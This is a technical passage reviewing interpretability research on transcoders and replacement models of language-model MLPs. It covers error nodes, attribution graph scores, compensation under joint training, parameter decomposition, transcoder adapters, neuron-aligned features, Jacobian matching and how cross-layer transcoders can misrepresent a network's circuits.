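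Researchers can't reliably predict such damage from reconstruction error alone. Shabalin and Piotrowski built a different replacement for the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B. They kept only the most active neurons in each MLP, about 50 per token, and passed the resulting output through a trained linear map. This replacement left much more variance unexplained than transcoders did, yet the resulting model had a lower KL divergence from the original. Adding terms to the reconstruction reduced the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence.

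They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behavior. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because they trained the linear map partly on KL divergence, while ordinary transcoders are trained only on reconstruction error. Without the map, the pruned neurons did badly on both measures. The result shows that better reconstruction doesn't always make a better replacement, but some of the advantage probably comes from the training objective rather than the neurons.

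### Restoring exact agreement on one prompt

A replacement model that often gives different answers is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its activations, and make three changes:

1. Transcoders replace the MLPs.
2. The attention patterns and the numbers by which normalisation divides stay fixed at their recorded values.
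3. At every layer and token position, the model adds back the part of the MLP output that the transcoder missed.

The third change adds an error node at each layer and position. Each node holds, as a constant vector, the difference y − ŷ between the true MLP output and its reconstruction on a given prompt. The first transcoder reads the original input, so adding this difference gives exactly the original output. The next layer therefore receives its original input too, and the same is true of every later layer. In the recursion, the constants cancel each new error, so no error is left for later layers to amplify. All activations and outputs on that prompt match the original model's.

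The exact match is not evidence that the transcoders are good, because transcoders that always output zero would also match perfectly, with the error nodes supplying everything. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise attributes the match to error nodes that absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but may diverge from it elsewhere. If a researcher changes the prompt or an activation, the error nodes keep their old values, although the true errors would be different. Researchers therefore need to test separately whether the two models respond alike to such changes.

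Fixing the attention patterns and normalisation makes the remaining connections between features linear. A feature's input, before its threshold applies, is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the prompt's tokens and error nodes. Researchers can draw these contributions as the edges of an attribution graph, which traces the computation from the prompt to the predicted token. Error nodes have no incoming edges because the graph does not explain how the errors arose.

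The graph doesn't show why the model attends to one position and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that information from the earlier "Sally" leads to the prediction "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, in which the model attends to that position because "Aunt" came before it.

Error nodes can also hide most of a computation. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Haiku refused a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace the features behind the refusal back to the request. After removing minor nodes and edges from their graphs for image features, Mazur and colleagues found that features accounted for 46% of the input to the feature under study, error nodes for 30% and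 the model's own inputs for 12%. The error nodes included some contributions that the procedure had not traced further, so transcoder errors alone accounted for less than 30%. In the graphs for text features, 84% of the input came from features.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores summarise how much of an attribution graph depends on error nodes. Both start from a matrix A with one row for each target node and one column for each source. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide each node's incoming edges by their total, so that they sum to 1. A path's strength is the product of its edges. The influence matrix adds up paths of every length:

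```
B = A + A² + A³ + …  =  (I − A)⁻¹ − I
```

The replacement score is the fraction of the influence on the predicted token that starts at the prompt's tokens and passes only through features. The rest starts at error nodes. The completeness score is the fraction of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over the graph with more weight on nodes that influence the prediction more.

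For example, suppose a prompt token, an error node and a feature lead to one predicted token:

| Target | From the prompt token | From the error node | From the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Predicted token | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The only path from the prompt to the prediction runs through the feature and has strength 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The error node has a direct path of strength 0.1 and an indirect one of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, for a total of 0.46. The replacement score is therefore 0.54. The completeness score is a weighted average of the fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. That fraction is 0.9 for the prediction, which has a weight of 1, and 0.6 for the feature, which has a weight of 0.9. The score is therefore (0.9 + 0.54) / 1.9, or about 0.76.

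Completeness counts a feature's contribution in full even if an error node produced much of that feature's activation. The replacement score does not, so it falls as paths get longer. If 90% of each node's input came from non-error nodes, completeness would be 0.9 at any depth, but the replacement score would be 0.9⁴ = 0.66 for paths of four steps and 0.59 for paths of five.

Cross-layer transcoders reduce this build-up of errors by shortening the paths. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' graphs, for an analogy between countries and capitals, the average path had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. The per-layer graph included a chain of seven steps, all features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder represented with features at layer 1. A shorter path is easier to read, but if the original model repeats the step at every layer, the cross-layer graph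 misrepresents how that model works.

Ameisen and colleagues report replacement scores of 0.61 for a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 for per-layer transcoders on a single prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The completeness scores were almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78, as one would expect if much of the difference in replacement scores came from path length. Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts and found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved them most, while adding features gave diminishing returns. They show these averages in plots, and the scores from the single prompt are not a substitute for them.

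Zhuo and colleagues give numerical averages over 100 prompts for Qwen3-8B-Base. All four methods in their table are cross-layer transcoders and differ only in how they choose the active features:

| How features become active | L0 | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU thresholds | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Same number in every layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
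| Thresholds estimated from training batches | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| One total shared between layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

These averages are close to the single cross-layer example for replacement and higher for completeness. Zhuo and colleagues don't give an average for per-layer transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports higher scores on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness. Its transcoders left 20% to 30% of the variance unexplained, about the same as in Qwen3-8B, but GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B have less than half as many layers, which may keep paths shorter. Zhuo and colleagues also excluded easy predictions, so the difference in scores doesn't show that one set of transcoders is better.

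More active features can raise the replacement score without better reconstruction. JumpReLU has the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to its larger number of active features. As an extreme case, Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph that includes every neuron of the original MLPs has no reconstruction error and scores 1. Such a graph is far too large to read. Scores are therefore comparable only at a similar L0.

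The graphs that researchers read also explain less than the full graphs. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes and can then count them as errors. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70.

Neither score measures how errors would build up if the replacement model ran on its own. The error nodes restore the original activations at every layer, so each feature has the value it would have under the clean-input protocol. Neither score therefore penalizes a transcoder that responds badly to drifting inputs, although it could cause large errors under the error-propagating protocol.

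## Training many replaced layers on the model's output

When the replacement model runs on its own, each transcoder's inputs drift from those in the original model, and local training never exposes it to these inputs. An obvious remedy is to run the replacement model with all the transcoders in place and train them together to minimize the KL divergence between its output and the original model's. The gradient passes back through every transcoder, so each one adapts to the errors of the others. Later transcoders can learn to correct earlier errors, which lowers the divergence, but they can also come to depend on those errors.

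### How later layers correct earlier errors

In the two-layer example used above for the three protocols, each MLP outputs a copy of its input and the residual stream goes from 1 to 2 to 4. Suppose the first transcoder outputs 1.1 instead of 1 and can't do better. The second transcoder multiplies its input by a number c, which training can set freely. Copying the MLP requires c = 1, but training on the final output gives that value only under the single-layer protocol. The last three columns show the error in the final value under each test:

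| Trained under | c | Error-propagating test | Clean-input test | Single-layer test (second layer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | 0.905 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.19 |
| Clean-input | 0.95 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Single-layer | 1 | +0.20 | +0.10 | 0 |

With error propagation, the second transcoder receives 2.1 and has to output 1.9 to reach 4. With clean inputs, it receives 2, but it still has to output 1.9 because the first transcoder's error remains in the stream. Each jointly trained version reaches exactly 4 under its own protocol by misrepresenting the second MLP.

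The correction here is no larger than the error it cancels. Joint training doesn't guarantee that, because transcoders can also create errors that only other transcoders remove. The first could add a vector v that its MLP never writes, and the second could detect v and subtract it. The output loss would still be zero. If the second transcoder received clean inputs, which lack v, it would not subtract v, and v would stay in the stream. A single SAE trained on the output can also produce the right output through a different computation, but the later layers are frozen, while in joint training the layers on both sides of an error can adapt to each other.

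### Tests under other protocols

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether this happens in a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They trained BatchTopK transcoders with 8, 16 or 32 active features per layer on the KL divergence of the output, using 500 million tokens. They trained both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders with error propagation and with clean inputs, and also trained per-layer transcoders one layer at a time. Then they tested each set under all three protocols. The original model's loss was 2.71 nats, and the per-layer transcoders raised it by these amounts:

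| Trained under | Tested under | Cross-entropy increase (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | Error-propagating | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating | Clean-input | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Clean-input | Clean-input | 0.18 at best |
| Clean-input | Error-propagating | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Single-layer | Single-layer | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| Single-layer | All four MLPs replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |

A loss increase of 0.18 nats lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by 16%, and an increase of 2.9 nats divides it by 18. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Overall, the mismatched tests gave increases 3 to 20 times as large as the matched ones.

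Exact copies of the MLPs would do no damage under any protocol, so heavy damage under one protocol means that some transcoder's output differs from its MLP's on the inputs in that test. For the transcoders trained with error propagation, the unfamiliar inputs were the original model's own activations, where matching the MLP matters most, so it is a weak defence to say that any network does badly on inputs unlike its training data.

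The objection is stronger for the transcoders trained on clean inputs, because the error-propagating test gave them activations that the original model never produces. But the transcoders trained one layer at a time had also seen only original activations in training, and with all four in place they raised the loss by at most 0.99. Unfamiliar inputs alone therefore don't explain an increase of 2.9 or more. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that joint training leads each transcoder to compensate for the others' systematic errors as well as approximate its own MLP.

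The single-layer transcoders also indicate how much damage to expect without compensation. Replacing one MLP did 0.13 to 0.19 of damage, which would total 0.52 to 0.76 across four. Replacing all four together did only slightly more damage than that, because errors have little room to compound in four layers.

Someone who only wants a sparse model that runs by itself might still prefer the transcoders trained with error propagation, which raised the loss by as little as 0.32. They are worse for attribution graphs because error nodes there give every feature clean inputs, and these transcoders did badly on clean inputs. The error nodes would therefore have to supply more of the output.

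Training on the output also made the features less reproducible. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders with five random seeds, matched each feature to the most similar one from another seed, and averaged the cosine similarities. The average for per-layer transcoders was 0.81 after local training and 0.44 after training on the output one layer at a time. For cross-layer transcoders, it was 0.61 after local training and 0.35 after joint training with clean inputs. They are unsure how much weight to give this result, because a network may have many equally faithful decompositions.

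The experiment covers one small model and at most 32 active features per layer. Its three-protocol comparison leaves out locally trained transcoders, so single-layer transcoders are the nearest substitute. Nobody has shown that the problem grows with depth, although a deeper model would give transcoders more layers in which to compensate.

### Requiring the output to survive worst-case removal

Bushnaq and colleagues' own method also trains on the model's output, but it tries to rule out compensation through a stricter objective. Adversarial parameter decomposition, which they abbreviate as VPD, splits the model's weights instead of fitting a new network to its activations. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple parts:

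```
W  = sum over c of  U_c V_cᵀ  +  Δ
W′ = sum over c of  m_c · U_c V_cᵀ  +  m_Δ · Δ      with  g_c ≤ m_c ≤ 1  and  0 ≤ m_Δ ≤ 1
```

Each part U_c V_cᵀ reads one direction and writes another, and Δ is what the parts leave out. A second network estimates the importance g_c of each part at each token, from 0 to 1. A part with importance 1 has to stay at full strength, but a part with importance 0 can have any strength m_c between 0 and 1, and so can Δ.

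The main loss is the KL divergence between the original output and the output with weights W′. Half of it uses random strengths, and the other half uses strengths that an adversary chooses by gradient ascent to maximise the divergence. The output must therefore stay close to the original even under the worst possible removal of everything the method classes as unimportant. Further terms push the importances toward zero, penalise parts that are important too often, and keep Δ small.

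Removing all the unimportant parts at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so both could count as unimportant under the weaker test. Removing only one shifts the logit by 5, so both are important under the stricter test.

A lookup table would also pass the weaker test. For each text in the training data, one could invent a separate set of weights that gives the right output, and call those weights important only for that text. This would reproduce every output but reveal nothing about how the model works. It fails the stricter test, because weights invented for one text would disrupt the output on another if the adversary left them switched on.

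An unrestricted adversary would make the test too strict, however. Suppose 100 unused parts each raise or lower a logit by 0.01 at random. Together they typically shift it by about 0.1, but an adversary that removed only the ones that lower it would shift it by about 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues don't want to count such parts as important, so in evaluation they make the adversary use the same strengths throughout a batch of texts, which makes it hard to exploit the noise in any one text.

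VPD split the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices into about 10,000 active parts, of which the model needed 205 per token on average. With every part at full strength and Δ left out, the loss was 2.72 nats. It was 2.84 with random strengths and 2.94 when only the parts with importance above zero remained. VPD doesn't train on intermediate activations, but it matched them almost as well as a version that did, with a squared error of 0.41 compared with 0.33.

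Its robustness to the adversary is limited:

| Adversary's optimisation steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts therefore destroys the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think much greater robustness is achievable, but have no firm answer to how much an explanation needs. They suggest asking which removals a researcher would realistically make.

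When Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD only to the MLPs, it raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 nats under all three protocols. Under matched protocols, the best transcoders raised the loss less. For example, transcoders with 16 active features that were trained and tested on clean inputs raised it by 0.23 nats. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's higher loss as a consequence of faithfulness, since a replacement that is allowed to compensate for known errors should achieve a lower loss than one that isn't.

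VPD's figures are hard to reconcile. Replacing one MLP increased the loss about as much as replacing four, though it should do less damage, as it did for the single-layer transcoders. The increase was also larger than the 0.23 nats VPD lost when it kept only important parts in all 24 matrices, including attention. These figures show that VPD avoids the collapse seen in jointly trained transcoders, but they are weaker evidence that its parts are the model's own mechanisms. The finding that joint training makes transcoders brittle doesn't depend on VPD.

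In a post announcing the work, Bushnaq and colleagues call parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for use at scale. But the paper describes 67 million parameters as small and lists better adversaries and importance estimates among the improvements that larger models may need. Training took 400,000 steps, each with several extra passes for the adversary, so the compute required is also an obstacle.

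### Modelling only the difference between two models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, trained transcoders jointly in a much larger model by giving them a smaller job. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version fine-tuned to reason at length before answering. A transcoder adapter T learns only what fine-tuning changed in an MLP:

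```
MLP_reasoning(x) ≈ MLP_base(x) + T(x)
```

The replacement model takes its attention blocks and other weights from the reasoning model, and uses a base MLP plus an adapter in each of the 28 layers. The loss has four faithfulness terms with equal weight, plus an L1 penalty:

```
  KL divergence of the replacement's output from the reasoning model's
+ squared error of the activations after each layer, relative to their squared length
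+ KL divergence when the replacement runs layers 1 to k and the reasoning model the rest
+ KL divergence when the reasoning model runs layers 1 to k and the replacement the rest
+ sparsity penalty
```

The third and fourth terms, called bridging losses, discourage compensation between adapters. If a later adapter relied on an earlier one's error, the output would get worse when the reasoning model ran the early layers, because that error would be missing. If an early adapter relied on a later one to correct its error, the output would get worse when the reasoning model ran the later layers. There are 2²⁸, or about 268 million, ways to mix original and replaced layers, so Hu and colleagues sample one switching point k at each step.

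The adapters needed very few active features. The table shows how often each model's top-ranked token differed from the reasoning model's:

| Model | Active features per layer | Disagreement on the top token |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 39.2% |
| Reasoning model with base MLPs, no adapters | – | 28.5% |
| With the sparsest adapters | 0.1 | 13.6% |
| With the densest adapters | 10 | 9.2% |
| With fine-tuned MLPs instead of adapters | – | 8.5% |

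The last row is a rough limit for this training data, which came from a different reasoning model. The replacement could also write answers thousands of tokens long, and it typically recovered 50% to 90% of the accuracy that fine-tuning had added on mathematics and science tests. But small errors built up over long answers. With 1.4 active features per layer, 8.3% of answers degenerated into repetition, compared with 0.2% for the reasoning model.

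Hu and colleagues also replaced only the first few layers, only the last few, or a single one. The divergence was always lower than with all layers replaced. The opposite happened with Bushnaq and colleagues' jointly trained transcoders when they received the original model's activations. The bridging losses directly train for part of Hu and colleagues' result, so that part isn't independent evidence. Replacing a single layer in the middle of the model is a better test, because the bridging losses cover single-layer replacement only for the first and last layers.

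When the adapters were trained without the bridging losses, the activations still matched the original model's closely, but the divergence under partial replacement rose substantially, most of all when adapters replaced only the final layers. The later adapters had evidently come to depend on the earlier ones, even though the activations they received were close to the original. Adding a penalty on activation error, as Braun and colleagues did for single SAEs, may therefore not be enough to prevent this dependence when many layers are trained together.

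Hu and colleagues found 5,623 adapter features, 2.4% of the total, that seemed to make the model produce hesitation words like "wait". Removing them from the adapters cut the average answer from 7,800 tokens to 3,500. Subtracting half of their contribution from the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with only a slight loss of accuracy. Subtracting all of it made the text incoherent, perhaps because the encoders were receiving unfamiliar inputs.

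The adapters had an easier task than ordinary transcoders because the base MLPs still computed most of the output. The adapters don't explain that computation or the changes that fine-tuning made to attention. The study also covers only one pair of models, so it doesn't show that bridging losses would keep full transcoders from compensating.

### Sparse neurons as an alternative to transcoders

Training on reconstruction avoids compensation between layers, but it may spend features on details that have no effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by asking what transcoders add to the neurons that the MLP already has. The models they studied use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers:

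```
a_i = σ(gate_i · x) × (up_i · x)
```

Here gate_i and up_i are rows of two weight matrices, and σ(x) is close to zero for negative x and close to x for large positive x. A strongly active neuron responds mainly to the direction up_i + gate_i when its value is positive and to up_i − gate_i when its value is negative. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and keep only the most active features at each token.

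These pruned neurons, followed by a trained linear map, gave Gemma 3 4B a lower KL divergence than transcoders did but left more variance unexplained. The same pattern appeared in other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. Without the map, the reconstruction in Gemma 3 4B was worse than always guessing the average output, probably because Gemma 3 normalises the output of each MLP.

The maps are large. Each one in Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 × 2,560 weights, which adds up to about 223 million over 34 layers. Because their training included the KL divergence, the maps could also have learned to compensate for one another, as Bushnaq and colleagues' transcoders did. The reconstruction term should limit this, but finding out by how much would require a test under other protocols.

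Their second line of evidence comes from publicly available transcoders rather than the maps. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. At a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, these features accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activations. They made up a much smaller share of the dictionaries, but they activated more than 10 times as often as other features. They were less common in early layers.

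Neuron features supply nearly all of the agreement between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's. When k features are active, the transcoder's Jacobian is a sum of k simple matrices:

```
J_transcoder = sum over active features of  (decoder direction) (encoder direction)ᵀ
```

Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the cosine similarity between this matrix and the MLP's Jacobian at the same token. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3. Neuron features alone gave the same value, while all the other features together gave about 0.05.

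Sparsity explains much of why the similarity is as low as 0.3, but not all of it. A sum of k such matrices has rank at most k, so it can't match a full Jacobian. If all 2,560 singular values of the Jacobian were equal, the highest possible similarity with 47 active features would be √(47/2,560), or 0.14. Real singular values are unequal, which raises this limit. Pruned neurons came fairly close to the limit in late layers, and transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than the neurons.

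The researchers also argue that the remaining features are largely arbitrary. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When each transcoder had 32,000 features, about 9,800 reappeared in the other, and 78% of those were neuron features. Many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions.

This argument is much weaker for JumpReLU transcoders, the type in *Gemma Scope 2*. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 reappeared with a different seed, but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so most of the reproducible features didn't match any single neuron. The researchers had saved the starting point of only one JumpReLU transcoder, and most of its live features had moved far from it. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave these features for future work.

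A case study on arithmetic raises a similar doubt. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B mainly to 28 neurons in one layer, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 features in a transcoder that write to the same directions. Subtracting all 87 from the MLP's output lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 that closely matched neurons lowered it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. The 24 do contribute to the result, since removing them along with the 63 lowered accuracy by 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone, but the researchers take them to be artifacts of incomplete training. VPD tests removals in combination to handle cases like this.

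Transcoders also represent some things that single neurons don't. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect common two-word phrases such as "social security". For 76% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best *Gemma Scope 2* feature contained the phrase, while for single neurons the share was close to zero. *Gemma Scope 2* transcoders also had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons at 10 to 100 active features per token. It remains uncertain whether the original model uses these finer features or whether they only help the transcoder with reconstruction.

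### Reconstruction as a training target

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained several transcoders with the same sparsity on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, some of them with features tied more closely to neurons:

| Transcoder with 32 active features | Variance unexplained | KL divergence | Jacobian similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 1.29 | 0.225 |
| Encoder starts at neuron directions | 20.9% | 1.16 | 0.238 |
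| Each feature active only with its own neuron | 22.1% | 1.15 | 0.230 |
| Added penalty pulls features toward groups of four neurons | 21.3% | 1.38 | 0.232 |

The standard transcoder has the best reconstruction but the worst Jacobian, and two of the others have a lower KL divergence. The differences are small and may partly be noise. A standard transcoder with 64 active features did better than all four on every measure (16.6%, 0.77 and 0.276). Reconstruction error is therefore useful for comparing transcoders when one has many more active features than the other, but it is a poor guide for choosing between equally sparse ones.

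A transcoder with no reconstruction error can still have the wrong Jacobian. Suppose two inputs, x1 and x2, are always equal in the data, and the MLP outputs x1. A transcoder that outputs x2 matches the MLP on all the data. But the MLP's Jacobian is (1, 0) and the transcoder's is (0, 1), so their similarity is zero.

The mismatch does no harm as long as x1 and x2 stay equal. Jacobian similarity weights every input direction equally, including those in which real activations never vary, so a low score may overstate the problem for a transcoder that receives only the original model's activations. The mismatch matters when a researcher's intervention, an error from an earlier transcoder, or some other change moves the input outside the range of real activations. For example, if an earlier error raised x1 alone, the MLP's output would change but the transcoder's would not.

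Joint training on the output exposes transcoders to such errors, but it rewards them for restoring the right final output, not for responding as the MLP would. Local reconstruction compares each transcoder with its own MLP, but only on undisturbed inputs. A natural combination would feed the same disturbed activations to each MLP and its transcoder and train the transcoder to match the MLP. The bridging losses and VPD's adversary come closer to this than either standard objective, because both train a replacement under more than one set of conditions. However, both evaluate the result by the model's final output, so they would still miss differences between layers that cancel out in every combination tested.

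## Whether a replacement computes in the same way as the model

A replacement is mechanistically faithful if it reaches its outputs through the same internal steps as the original model. Researchers cannot compare the steps one by one, because the replacement has features where the original model has neurons. Ameisen and colleagues instead make the same change to the activations of both models and compare the effects, which should match if the models compute in the same way.

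Three other properties are easier to measure, but none of them guarantees mechanistic faithfulness:

| Property | What has to agree | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Low reconstruction error | Each layer's output on familiar text | Responses to unfamiliar inputs, and the steps within a layer |
| Output faithfulness | Final predictions on the test text | Everything inside the model |
| Good behavior on new data | Results on unfamiliar inputs | The steps that produce those results |

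Even a replacement that matches the model's outputs perfectly on new data may compute them differently. For example, two sorting programs can return the same list for every input, although one swaps neighboring items and the other merges sorted halves.

### Describing activations and describing computation

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that moving from SAEs to transcoders introduced a new risk. An SAE describes what an activation vector contains. If its features are interpretable and account for the vector, the description is valid, even if it makes the model's computation hard to follow. A transcoder also describes how an MLP turns its input into its output. It can have interpretable features and low error but compute the output differently from the MLP, in which case its output may differ from the MLP's on unfamiliar inputs.

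The argument about SAEs assumes that they reconstruct the activations well. In the earlier toy case, the SAE trained end to end reconstructed them poorly, and it also misled researchers about the computation.

Olah adds that a transcoder's computation can differ from the model's only to a limited extent, because each transcoder has to match the model's state after a single nonlinear step. Two sorting programs that had to hold the same contents in memory after every step would probably be the same program. Training only on the final output doesn't require these intermediate states to match. But Olah shows with a small example that a transcoder can still compute a single layer differently from the model.

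### A feature that memorises one data point

The model in this example computes the absolute value of each entry of its input, using two ReLU neurons per entry:

```
y_i = |x_i| = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)
```

Each input entry is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. When Olah trained a transcoder on this data, it learned almost exactly these two features for each entry.

Olah then made one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), appear again and again in the training data. The model has no special treatment for p, which it handles with the ordinary neurons for the first three entries. But even when p made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature that contributes

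```
p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)
```

to the output. If λ is 1 and b is 2, this feature has an activation of 1 on p, because p·p is 3, and its output is then exactly p. On most other inputs p·x is below 2 and the feature is inactive.

The ordinary features now have to stay inactive on p, or the output would be too large. Olah found that they had rotated to do so. Suppose, for illustration, that the feature for x1 becomes ReLU(x1 − x2 − x3) and the features for x2 and x3 change in the same way. The first three entries are then:

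| Input | Model's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 1, 1) | (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder gives the correct output on p and on inputs with one positive entry and two zeros. It is wrong close to p, where lowering one input lowers all three outputs. It is also wrong when the only non-zero entry is negative, since (−0.8, 0, 0) activates the features for x2 and x3.

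A sparsity penalty favours the memorising solution because it activates only one feature on p, where the ordinary solution activates three. If p makes up 5% of the data, average L0 falls by 0.1. An L1 penalty that weights each activation by the length of its decoder vector also falls on p, from 3 to √3, or about 1.73. The transcoder then makes errors on some of the other inputs in which the first three entries are not all zero, but such inputs are rare if most entries are zero. Olah varied the amount of repetition and the strength of the sparsity penalty, and found that their product determined whether memorising features formed.

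A feature of this kind can be correct, because language models memorise some passages and a faithful transcoder should have features for those. But the feature looks the same whether the model memorised the passage or only the transcoder did.

### Matching the Jacobian

The two computations give the same output on p, but their Jacobians there are very different. For the first three entries they are:

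```
model:   1 0 0        transcoder:   1 1 1
         0 1 0                      1 1 1
         0 0 1                      1 1 1
```

Each output of the model depends only on its own input, while each output of the transcoder depends on all three inputs. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the sum of the squared differences between the two matrices, which is 6 in this case.

For a language model, computing the full matrices at every token would be far too expensive. GPT-2 small's would have 768 × 768 entries for each layer. Olah avoids this with random vectors. If D is the difference between the Jacobians and every entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, then

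```
sum of squared entries of D  =  average of ‖D v‖²
```

The identity holds because products of different entries of v average to zero and the square of each entry is 1. In the example, two of the eight possible vectors have entries that all share the same sign, and these give ‖Dv‖² = 12. The other six give 4, so the average is 6, which matches the identity. Training can use one random vector at a time, so it needs only the product of each Jacobian with that vector.

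With this penalty, the memorising feature disappeared from Olah's transcoder, but the ordinary features for the first three entries remained slightly rotated. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and tested the penalty only on this toy problem.

The penalty also has a loophole. A transcoder can learn features that barely activate but have a steep slope, which changes the Jacobian without contributing much to the output. For example, ReLU(x1 − 0.99) is 0.01 on p, but its slope there is 1. An L1 penalty barely penalizes such a feature, while a count of active features penalizes it as much as any other active feature. Olah found that a tanh penalty, which is closer to a count, helped significantly. Another possible defence is to penalize the size of each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which equals the length of its encoder vector times the length of its decoder vector.

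A perfect match to the model's Jacobian may not be desirable. If the model is in superposition, a feature may be spread over 10 neurons that also help represent other features. Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the active feature and nine small ones for the others. The small ones are interference, and a good description should leave them out. Nobody knows how much of a real model's Jacobian is interference, so there is no agreed score that a faithful transcoder should reach.

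*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the Jacobians of transcoders and MLPs in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The Jacobians appeared to become less similar as the transcoders got larger, which is worrying because researchers usually make transcoders larger to improve them.

Their alternative replaces single features with whole linear maps, each of which is active on only some tokens:

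```
f(x) = sum over t of  φ(e_t · x − b_t) · U_t V_t x
```

Here φ is the activation function that switches map t on or off. With the same number of active units, these mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did, and the match was more stable as the mixtures grew. Some of this advantage is built in, because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features, whereas a single map in the researchers' best configuration had a rank between 32 and 512. The extra similarity could also include interference that Olah would prefer to leave out. The maps are also harder to use in circuit analysis, because they have no fixed output direction and some of their roles were not clearly interpretable.

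Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neuron-like features account for nearly all of a transcoder's Jacobian similarity. They also note that a Jacobian describes only the response to very small changes, so their results don't show how transcoders respond to larger interventions.

### How a cross-layer transcoder can skip a step

Olah's example concerns one layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a different failure, in which a transcoder gets every layer's output right but misrepresents how the layers depend on one another. The researchers built a two-layer network by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Each input is 1 for true and −1 for false, and the network computes

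```
layer 0:   e = ReLU(a − b − 1)      f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
           g = ReLU(c − d − 1)      h = ReLU(d − c − 1)
layer 1:   i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)
```

If a is true and b is false, e is 1. If b is true and a is false, f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The neurons g and h do the same for c and d. The sum in layer 1 reaches 2 only if both XORs are true, and i is 1 only in that case. Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream.

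The researchers trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed the outputs of the two layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder at layer 1 read only e, f, g and h, as the network does. The cross-layer transcoder, given enough features and a strong enough sparsity penalty, used no layer-1 features at all:

```
network:                  a, b, c, d → e, f, g, h → i
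cross-layer transcoder:   a, b, c, d → e, f, g, h
                          a, b, c, d → i
```

Its eight living features were all at layer 0 and worked as a lookup table. Four of them detected the four inputs for which the whole expression is true and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer directly.

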